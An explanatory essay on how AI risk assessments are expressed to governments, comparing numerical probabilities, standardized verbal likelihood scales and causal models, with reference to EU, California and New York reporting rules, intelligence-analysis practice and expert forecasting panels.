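# Numbers, words or causal models: how to communicate AI risk assessments to governments

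## What governments are told about AI risk, and in what form

An AI risk assessment is a judgement about what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Governments use these assessments to decide whether to regulate the technology, test it, prepare for accidents or leave it alone. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Risk science, a field that emerged in the 1980s after work on nuclear power and other hazards, defines risk more loosely as uncertainty about the consequences of an activity for something that people value, together with the severity of those consequences. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adopts this looser definition. An assessment without a probability is incomplete under the EU's definition, but risk scientists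 treat probability as only one way to describe what the analyst does not know.

An analyst can present a risk to a decision-maker in three main forms. A *point probability* is a single number for how likely a defined event is by a defined date, such as 12%. A *verbal probability scale* is a fixed list of words, such as "unlikely" and "likely", usually with a numerical range for each. A *causal model* is an explicit account of the steps by which a harm would occur and of what makes each step more or less likely. Analysts often pair a causal model with *competing hypotheses*, which are rival explanations or forecasts that they check against the same evidence. An analyst can use all three forms at once, but briefings are short, and the forms' defenders disagree about which should come first.

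### Who reports, and under what rules

Developers of the most capable AI models face written rules on what they must report. In Europe, these come from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act. In the United States, the main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, apply to developers with revenues above $500 million a year that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds and much of the same wording because New York amended it to match SB 53 more closely, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers can already register, according to EconoTimes'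 *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

| | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the assessment | The EU's AI Office | The public; for risks from a developer's internal use of its models, the state Office of Emergency Services | The public; for internal use, an office in the Department of Financial Services |
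| When | By the time the model goes on the market, with some delay possible | Before or at release; for internal use, normally every three months | As in California |
| Form of the estimate | Score, matrix, probability distribution or other adequate format, in numbers or words | None prescribed | None prescribed |
| Account of how the harm would occur | Scenarios and risk modelling for each risk | None prescribed | None prescribed |
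| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

Only the European text covers the form of risk estimates in any detail, and it gives developers a wide choice. They must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but the Code's examples of how to express these include a one-word score ("moderate" or "critical"), a matrix with entries such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", and a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. The measure does not assign a percentage to "unlikely", so two developers could use the word for quite different probabilities and both comply.

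The Code is much stricter about reasoning. Developers must write scenarios, model each risk, and report their assumptions and uncertainties. They must also list the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing the model would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them occurs. These conditions resemble what intelligence analysts call *indicators*, which are observable events, chosen in advance, that would show a hypothesis or a step in a causal model coming true. So the European rules require something like a causal model but let developers choose between numbers and words. Developers set their risk thresholds by what a model can do and may leave out probability estimates, so the release decision may not depend on a probability estimate in either form.

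The two American statutes define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as material, or over what period. Developers must summarise their assessments and the results, but on the face of the text, "low" is as acceptable as a full probabilistic model. Both laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. It is easier to show that "1%" was misleading than that "low" was, so this ban may well lead companies' lawyers to prefer the vaguer word.

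Public questioning has not produced much precision either. 張 (2026) reports in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* that at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say clearly how great the risk of catastrophic harm from AI is.

Governments also hear from scientists. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote *International AI Safety Report 2026* for governments, with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They make no policy recommendations but aim to help with what they call the "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Most of the report synthesises evidence in prose, and its likelihood words can be very loose. In the summary, they call it "plausible"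 that AI progress up to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. That covers nearly every possibility without showing which they think most probable. To be more specific, they added scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects numerical probabilities from experts.

Bengio and colleagues also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests "could not rule out" that the models would help novices to develop biological weapons. Developers often use this phrase, but it has no place on a defined scale and could mean a probability of 0.1% or 60%. Even experts who give likelihoods disagree widely about whether humans could lose control of AI systems, where the evidence is thinnest, according to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines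 AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. In July, the United Nations (2026) opened a second scientific channel by releasing the preliminary report of its own panel on AI. The panel's first full report is due in 2027.

Intelligence agencies report to heads of government mostly in secret, so outsiders know more about the agencies' drafting rules than about their assessments of AI. American agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which assigns percentage ranges to a fixed list of probability words.

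### Probability of what, and by when

The Code also has developers forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. These forecasts may be time ranges or probability distributions. A taskforce of the companies that signed the Code has discussed how to combine them into one view for the whole industry, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. However, each company defines its own tiers, so two forecasts may refer to different events, in which case their average would be meaningless.

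Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, use a weather forecast to show that one probability can have several meanings. A "40% chance of rain" may mean that it rained on 40% of similar days in the past. It may also mean that rain will fall for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain, or that it will fall on 40% of the area. A probability of harm from AI can also be ambiguous. If each conversation with a chatbot independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm in a year with a million conversations is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A developer could report "one in a million" and a regulator "63%" without disagreeing about any fact. Gasiola and colleagues note that the European Commission has set no method for calculating risk under the AI Act, and warn that companies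 may engage in "risk hacking" by choosing whichever interpretation suits them.

A hypothetical case with invented figures makes the forms easier to compare. A government has to decide whether to require official testing of AI models before their release. The risk is a cyberattack, carried out with substantial help from an AI model, that cuts power to at least one million people in one country for at least a day. The probability of such an attack between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029 is 12%, and it would cost $10 billion.

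Small changes to the time period or kind of attack in this definition can change the estimate a great deal. If the danger stays constant over time, 12% in three years is equivalent to about 4% in one year or about 35% in ten, but the three figures would make very different headlines. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts towards catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and the $1 billion threshold covers damage to property. A team of human hackers who steered a model through each stage could cut power to a million people and still fall outside that part of the definition. An analyst who put the grid attack at 12% and a developer who reported a much lower figure under SB 53 might therefore both be right.

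Here is the judgement in each form:

- As a number: "There is a 12% probability that an AI-assisted cyberattack will cut power to at least a million people for a day or more by the end of 2029. The cost would be about $10 billion."
- In words from the American intelligence scale, where "very unlikely" covers 5% to 20%: "It is very unlikely that an AI-assisted cyberattack will cut power to at least a million people for a day or more by the end of 2029. The cost would be severe."
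- As a causal model with a rival hypothesis: "Attackers would need a capable model, a way into the grid's control systems and a means to stop engineers from restoring power for a day. If hacking skill is what holds attackers back, better models raise the danger; if they lack knowledge of grid equipment, better models may add little. A test in which a model disrupted a replica control system without expert help would favour the first view."

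With the number, an official can calculate the expected loss by multiplying the probability by the cost (0.12 × $10 billion = $1.2 billion). Each percentage point by which testing lowered the probability would reduce that loss by $100 million. The range covered by "very unlikely" gives an expected loss between $500 million and $2 billion. The causal version gives no expected loss, but it is the only one of the three with information about whether testing would help. The test it mentions would yield *diagnostic evidence*, which is much more likely under one hypothesis than under another.

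Governments also need more than an expected loss to make a decision. Gasiola and colleagues point out that multiplying probability by severity can make an extreme but improbable harm look minor. They argue that the AI Act in effect puts severity first and considers probability afterwards.

### How likely, and how well founded

Suppose two teams both put the likelihood of the grid attack at 12%. One has years of incident records and repeated trials on replica equipment, while the other asked four specialists for a quick guess. The *likelihood* is the same, but the teams should differ in *analytic confidence*, which is how good an analyst thinks the basis of a judgement is. An official may reasonably pay for safeguards based on the first team's estimate and for more research based on the second's. Directive 203 tells American analysts to keep likelihood and confidence apart, because a sentence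 such as "we have low confidence that an attack is unlikely" is hard to understand.

Risk scientists make much the same distinction under another name. Wilson and colleagues recommend that assessors describe the knowledge behind a probability and grade it as strong, moderate or weak. Even a careful assessment may rest on weak knowledge if there is little data. They also describe interval probabilities, in which an assessor gives a range, say 25% to 50%, instead of a single figure. That range means the assessor thinks the event is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses and no more likely than getting heads in one. Research on AI often includes neither a grade nor a range. In the studies of hiring tools that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, three quarters of the results had no estimate of variability.

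Confidence depends on a further distinction, between chance and *epistemic uncertainty*. Chance is the variation that remains no matter how much we learn, such as whether a heatwave happens to strain the grid in the week of an attack. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Whether a particular model can break into a control system is a fact about that model, and a good enough test would settle it. Epistemic uncertainty matters more for the decision about testing, because tests can reduce it. After a round of tests, the 12% estimate might become 3% or 30%.

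A single percentage combines the two, and analysts disagree about how to combine them. Gasiola and colleagues contrast a strict frequentist, who takes probability from observed frequencies and may assign zero probability to an event that has never happened, with a Bayesian, who starts from a prior estimate and arrives at a probability above zero. The frequentist rule would reward a company for collecting less data. A cautious regulator might instead use the upper end of the plausible range, deliberately overstating the risk. The European Code requires a safety margin. When developers judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must allow for tests failing to draw out a model's full abilities and for the past accuracy of similar assessments.

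### Four effects of an assessment

Claims that one form "works better" than another can mean at least four things. The first is understanding, such as whether an official who reads "very unlikely" thinks of something near the 12% the analyst meant, or of 2%. The second is belief, since an official can understand the figure and still think the analyst is wrong. The third is choice in an experiment, where researchers give people an imaginary briefing and ask whether they would require testing. The fourth is real government action, where a ministry or legislature requires testing but would have acted differently if the assessment had come in another form.

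One of these effects can occur without the others. An official may understand the 12%, accept it and tick "require testing" in a researcher's questionnaire, then do nothing at work because the budget has gone or the industry objects. Most studies measure only understanding, belief and choice in an experiment, because researchers can randomly decide which of 300 volunteers read the number and which read the word, but no cabinet will let them do this with its briefings. Evidence on real action therefore comes mainly from official inquiries and case histories, which can't show what the same government would have done with a different memo.

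## The case for numerical probabilities

Officials can do harm by acting on a wrong assessment, so the researchers who want analysts to write numbers care about accuracy as well as persuasion. The best known are the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, the economist Richard Zeckhauser, and the psychologists Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers, David Mandel and Mandeep Dhami. They argue that readers know what a number means and can score it against events, combine it with other people's numbers and weigh it against costs.

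Advocates of numerical probabilities often cite a misunderstanding from 1961. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave a group of Cuban exiles about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean favourable odds and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, as Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018). Dhami and Mandel (2020), in *Words or numbers?*, concede that numbers are harder to get from analysts and that readers with poor numeracy may misunderstand them. But they think training and practice can reduce both problems, whereas the faults of probability words are inherent.

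An older objection is that probabilities make sense only for events that repeat, like coin tosses, and not for a war or a new kind of cyberattack. John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes both held versions of this view. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, answer that Bayesian methods let people report their beliefs about one-off events, and that policy decisions rest on such beliefs anyway. Friedman and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can coherently support a policy without believing that its chance of success is high enough for the benefits to outweigh the costs.

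The grid example shows how a decision can imply a probability. Suppose a $300 million testing programme would cut the risk of the $10 billion attack by a quarter, and an official rejects it purely because it costs more than it would save. The expected saving is 0.25 × p × $10 billion, where p is the probability of the attack. This is less than $300 million only if p is below 12%, so the official's decision implies a probability below 12% even if they never thought of a number.

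### Keeping score

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*. For one forecast, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For N forecasts, it is the average:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose two forecasters each estimate the chance that hackers will cause a power cut this year in each of ten countries, and hackers succeed in three. The first forecaster gave every country 30%. His squared error is 0.49 for each of the three countries with power cuts and 0.09 for each of the other seven, an average of 0.21. The second gave four countries 70% and six countries 10%, and all three power cuts happened in the group of four, so her average is 0.082. The first forecaster has perfect *calibration*,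 because events he called 30% likely happened 30% of the time, but no *discrimination*, because he didn't distinguish the countries at higher risk from the rest. His forecasts wouldn't help a government decide where to send its only available team of engineers.

Under this rule, exaggerating worsens an analyst's expected score. If she believes the probability is p but reports f, her expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, when f equals p. An analyst who believes 12% but writes 30% to get the minister's attention should expect a score 0.032 worse than if she had reported 12%.

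We can learn very little about a forecaster from a single forecast. The 12% forecast for the grid attack will score 0.014 if no attack comes by the end of 2029 and 0.774 if one does, but neither score would settle whether 12% was a sensible estimate. Judging a forecaster requires scores from many forecasts, and those scores can only be calculated from numerical probabilities. If an analyst writes "high confidence", nobody can tell whether to score it as 70% or 90%.

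### What one agency's scores looked like

*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy and so don't know how good their forecasts are. An exception was the division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat that covered the Middle East and Africa. Between March 2005 and December 2011, its 15 analysts attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts in internal versions of their reports. For *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes had outside experts check the outcomes. The final dataset contained 1,514 forecasts with a numerical probability, a clear outcome and complete data.

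The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their mean Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that occurred, would have scored 0.240. Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts with words such as "could" and "might", which were too vague to convert to numbers. When they added these back as 50%, the score rose only to 0.097, still well below 0.240.

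The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder questions and those that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes corrected much of it afterwards by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by treating 75% as 90%. This cut the typical gap between forecast and observed frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. But they warn other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasting record. The formula that best fitted the Canadian data would turn the 12% for the grid attack into about 1.2%, which would badly understate the risk if AI forecasters are not similarly underconfident.

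Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, welcomed the study but doubted that it showed analysts to be well calibrated in general. Ninety-six percent of the forecasts concerned events less than a year away, and more than half scored 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many questions were easy. They also noted that the Brier score treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, so an analyst whose only error was missing the Third World War could have an excellent score. These limits are serious for AI risk because the harms that worry governments most are rare, severe and often years away.

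The Canadian secretariat also left the numbers out of its finished reports. Its record is evidence that analysts can produce good probabilities, but not that officials make better decisions when they see those probabilities. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) used survey experiments with national security professionals to study how people react to numerical probabilities.

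### How much accuracy words lose

Mark Lowenthal, a veteran of American intelligence and the author of a leading textbook, doubted that writing 7 in 10 instead of 6 in 10 conveys anything except that the analyst feels surer. If analysts can't reliably distinguish between those probabilities, the extra detail is noise and a word would be just as informative.

Friedman and colleagues tested this with data from the Good Judgment Project, a team of researchers and volunteer forecasters that won a tournament funded by the American intelligence agencies' research arm. The data covered 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. Friedman and colleagues scored the original forecasts, replaced each number with the midpoint of the range covered by the matching word, and scored them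 again. For example, forecasts of 6%, 12% and 19% all count as "very unlikely" under Directive 203, so each became 12.5%.

They repeated this with two coarser systems. One used three ranges to represent low, moderate and high confidence. The other used two ranges to represent phrases such as "we assess", which convey only that something is probably true. The table gives the average percentage by which Brier scores got worse. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers in each year.

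| Forecasters | Average score with original numbers | Directive 203's seven ranges | Seven equal ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

This is strong evidence against "we assess" and against using confidence levels to convey probability, but much weaker evidence against a good seven-word scale. A loss of 0.7% would raise an average score from 0.153 to about 0.154, which few ministers would notice. The huge percentage losses for superforecasters are also easy to misread, because their scores were close to zero to begin with. Someone who gives 2% to an event that does not happen scores 0.0004. Rounding the 2% to 7% makes the score about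 twelve times worse, but it is still only 0.005.

Small probabilities matter a great deal for AI catastrophe, and the value of stating them precisely depends on who is forecasting. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which was interested in forecasts of mass atrocities, that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. That was true of superforecasters, whose scores became 86% worse on average when their forecasts below about 14% were rounded to a single value. For the whole pool of forecasters, the same rounding made the average score 3.4% worse but slightly improved the median. Under a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it improved both the average and the median. So an ordinary forecaster's choice between 1% and 5% may carry little information.

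The design has other limits. The study did not randomly assign forecasters to use words or numbers, and they made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. The method also assumes that readers take "very unlikely" to mean 12.5%, the midpoint of the official range. If they take it to mean something else, the real loss from using words is larger than the estimate.

Friedman and colleagues also found that the average superforecaster could reliably sort probabilities into about 11 categories. People randomly assigned to an hour of training could use more categories than the rest. Education and numeracy made little difference once the researchers controlled for forecasting skill. An agency could therefore try training its existing staff before hiring mathematicians.

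### Combining forecasts

Numbers also make it possible to pool several analysts' views. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, describe a method that averages the logarithms of the odds and gives some forecasters more weight than others. Suppose three analysts put the grid attack at 4%, 12% and 30%. The odds are 4 to 96, 12 to 88 and 30 to 70, and averaging their logarithms gives a pooled probability of 11.9%. If the analyst who said 4% has the best record and counts double, the result falls to 9.1%.

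On the Directive 203 scale, the same analysts would write "remote", "very unlikely" and "unlikely". A chairman could pick the middle phrase, but would have to turn the words back into numbers to give the best analyst double weight. The Good Judgment Project won its tournament by weighting forecasters by past performance and then moving the pooled estimate further from 50%. Pooling forecasts assumes that everyone is forecasting the same event, which is not a safe assumption for AI, as the companies' forecasts under the European Code show.

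### From a probability to a decision

The grid attack has an expected loss of $1.2 billion (a 12% chance of losing $10 billion), which gives a finance ministry a rough sense of scale. Spending $5 billion to prevent this one attack would be odd unless the government cared about something other than money or thought the worst case would cost far more than the average one.

The figure is much less useful for choosing between measures. Suppose the government can spend $200 million either on testing AI models or on spare transformers that let engineers restore power within hours. With a 12% probability of a day-long blackout, the expected loss is $1.2 billion. If testing would lower the probability to 11%, it would reduce the expected loss by $100 million, which is less than it costs. If the transformers would lower it to 8%, they would reduce the expected loss by $400 million, twice their cost.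 To choose between them, the government needs estimates of the probability with each measure in place, as well as the 12%.

A *conditional forecast*, which is a probability that holds only if a stated condition is met, supplies some of what is missing. Suppose analysts give rapid AI progress a 40% chance, and put the attack at 24% if progress is rapid and 4% if it is not. The overall probability is still 12%:

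(0.40 × 24%) + (0.60 × 4%) = 12%

But now the analysts have committed to part of a causal model, in which AI capability is a major cause of the danger. The official also knows to watch the pace of AI progress, because the expected loss doubles to $2.4 billion if evidence shows that progress is rapid and falls to $400 million if it is slow.

A conditional forecast does not prove cause and effect. Governments may be most likely to require testing after a near miss, when danger is already high. Attacks could then be more likely when testing is required than when it isn't, even if testing prevents some of them. To forecast a policy's effect, analysts have to compare what would happen with and without the policy in otherwise identical circumstances.

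### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The best current example of numerical forecasting on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, a series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its panel had 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and the surveys also include superforecasters and members of the public. The ninth wave, on major risks, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the results are in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

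Respondents estimated the chance of a catastrophe related to AI, defined as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive when that period began. They did so under different scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's forecasts were:

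| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports expert forecasts of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 when no scenario is specified. A minister who saw only the 2% would miss that experts think the danger by 2050 is five times as high if AI advances quickly. It is a separate question whether anyone can estimate such small probabilities well enough to use them.

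The panel thought smaller disasters far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. The causes forecasters named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, so the grid example is close to what they had in mind.

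Some of the forecasts are in dollars. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expected them to reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. A treasury can compare the $24 billion difference with the cost of better defences, though it does not show how much of that difference any defence would remove.

LEAP also defines its events precisely. Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because the models had already been released. If the forecast had been a looser phrase, such as "governments will probably crack down on AI", everyone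 could have claimed to be right.

The next wave asked about benefits under the same scenarios, so readers can compare them with the risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, a difference of about 1.1 million deaths a year. But rapid progress also adds four percentage points to the risk of catastrophe by 2050. In a world of eight billion people, a catastrophe of that size would kill at least 800 million, so the added risk amounts to at least 32 million expected deaths. At the 2050 rate, the health benefit would take nearly thirty years to prevent that many deaths. This comparison leaves out the longer lives and faster economic growth that the panel also expected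 from rapid progress, and the result would be very different if the 5% were really 0.5%. A reader who disagrees can say which number is wrong and redo the calculation.

Conditional forecasts can also show where experts disagree. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. If the same were true of the grid attack, a government would learn more from trials on replica control systems than from another forecast of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute has experimented with extending this method to "conditional trees", which link a forecast of AI catastrophe to a series of intermediate events.

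LEAP's scenarios, however, concern the pace of AI progress, which a ministry cannot simply choose. It needs forecasts conditional on the measures it could take, and asking hundreds of experts about every option would be slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) may eventually help. On this dashboard, AI models update their risk forecasts every week, including forecasts for faster and slower progress, and the Institute hopes to use such forecasts to study policies too. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists conditional questions among the tasks they have not yet shown they can do.

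## The case for a fixed scale of probability words

Most intelligence agencies report likelihood to governments in words. Defenders of this practice agree with advocates of numbers that "likely" is useless if the writer means 55% and the reader thinks of 90%. They propose choosing a few phrases, publishing a percentage range for each, and having every analyst use them.

### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

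In March 1951, a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of American intelligence report, warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA board that reviewed such estimates, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This alarmed the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed the odds were much lower.

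In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalled that he then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. They had worked over the sentence together and approved it without noticing that they disagreed. The estimate was the 29th in the series, and Kent wondered whether the board had spent five months agreeing only on words.

Kent and another board member, the lawyer Max Foster, set out to standardize the vocabulary. They first listed 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them. Their second attempt started from the odds and had only five levels. They reserved "possible" for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. Analysts were never to strengthen it, as in "serious possibility".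 Kent also disliked stacked hedges. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it likely" ought to mean about 56%, which no writer intends.

Some of Kent's colleagues liked the table, some laughed at it and some never bothered to find out what it was. He called his most serious opponents the "poets". They thought that fixed definitions gave language a false precision, and that a phrase like "may well" usefully hinted at the odds when the evidence was too weak for "probably". They also pointed out that many readers share their view of language and will miss a careful writer's distinctions. Kent admitted this and deplored it. Rank was another obstacle, since nobody would tell the director of the CIA that a phrase he had added to a draft was not allowed.

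Kent gave up on printing the table in every estimate. Standard scales came into official use only in the mid-2000s, partly because of the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion, according to *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018).

### The same 12% on different scales

The current American scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), the formal title of Directive 203. It was issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. The British scale, the Probability Yardstick, is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). NATO's five bands are in a draft of its *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* prepared for member states to ratify. Each column of the table runs from least to most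 likely, and the terms in bold cover the 12% estimate for the grid attack.

| United States | United Kingdom | NATO | Kent, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Highly unlikely: under 10% | **Almost certainly not: about 2–12%** |
| **Very unlikely: 5–20%** | **Highly unlikely: about 10–20%** | **Unlikely: 10–40%** | Probably not: about 20–40% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Even chance: 40–60% | Chances about even: about 40–60% |
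| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% | Likely: 60–90% | Probable: about 63–87% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Highly likely: over 90% | Almost certain: about 87–99% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | | |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% | | |

So the attack is "very unlikely" on the American scale, "highly unlikely" on the British one and "unlikely" on NATO's. Kent would have written that it would almost certainly not happen.

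The American and British terms for 12% sound alike and cover similar ranges, so they should cause little trouble. NATO's terms could cause much more, because "highly unlikely" means roughly 10% to 20% to a British analyst but less than 10% on NATO's scale. If a NATO officer copied the British judgement word for word, a reader who checked NATO's table would think the danger less likely than the British analyst did. "Highly likely" would cause the opposite error, because it means about 80% to 90% on the British scale and more than 90% on NATO's. An international panel on AI risk would need to agree on one table before drafting anything.

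Each scale is also awkward in places. The American ranges share their endpoints, so an estimate of exactly 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British yardstick has gaps, so an analyst who believes 7% must choose "remote chance" or "highly unlikely", though this is less of a problem than it seems because the boundaries are approximate. Dhami notes that an older scale at Britain's Defence Intelligence had no term for 11% to 14%, so an analyst there could not have reported the 12% without distorting it. Kent would probably have objected most to "realistic possibility", because he wanted "possibility" used without an adjective.

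A scale works only if analysts stick to it. ODNI allows a second set of terms, in which 12% is "highly improbable", but strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets. Under the common standards set by Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), analysts should explain any probability wording from outside the yardstick. British officials publish assessments of the war in Ukraine on Twitter, so they have also explained the terms to the public, in Defence Intelligence's *communicating probability*.

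### Confidence in a separate sentence

All three official systems have analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, separately from likelihood. NATO bases the rating mainly on the sources. High confidence requires good information from several means of collection, while fragmentary or dubious information gets a low rating. British analysts use an evaluation tool to consider the information, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The last consideration matters for AI because an analyst could have excellent test results for today's models but little basis for a judgement about 2029.

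The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), a National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, shows why American analysts must now put confidence and likelihood in separate sentences. The Council assessed "with low confidence that Iran probably has imported" some material usable in a weapon. "Probably" means the import was more likely than not, but "low confidence" seems to weaken that claim. A reader could put the probability at 70% or 50%, or be unable to estimate it.

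The estimate's first judgement has a different fault. The Council judged "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, but gave no likelihood. In an explanatory note, it warned that a high-confidence judgement could still be wrong, but did not say whether the chance of error was nearer 2% or 20%.

Under Directive 203, an analyst who has called the grid attack "very unlikely" could add a second sentence: "We have low confidence in this judgement because nobody has tested the latest models against the control systems our grid uses." The official can learn from this sentence what to fund next, even though it contains no probability. The UK government similarly asks its analysts to state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it.

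### Why agencies don't write the percentage

An agency that officially defines "very unlikely" as 5% to 20% could print the range instead of the words, but agencies mostly choose not to. In 2015, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the American military, told its analysts not to express likelihood in percentages, although it had tried them in two of its main product lines in 1976.

The official British reason for avoiding figures such as 55% is that most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so the figures would look too precise. This is a reasonable objection to a point probability, because an analyst who writes 12% for the grid attack may have no grounds for preferring it to 9% or 16%. It does not apply to a range, which is exactly as precise as the word that stands for it.

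A second argument is that numbers can make an assessment seem more rigorous than it is. In a note on the vocabulary of *The Iraq Estimate*, from January 2007, the National Intelligence Council explained that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". The Council left this sentence out of the note with its Iran estimate that November, but still used words rather than numbers.

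People can repeat a number without its caveats. Kent writes that officials once pressed his office for tables of how a foreign government might divide nuclear material it did not yet have among weapons it had not yet built. The analysts wrote caveats and, in case somebody separated them from the tables, overprinted the tables in red with an instruction never to use them without the caveats. An AI forecast is at least as easy to separate from its caveats, since a headline has room for "12%" but usually not for "low confidence, because nobody has run the tests".

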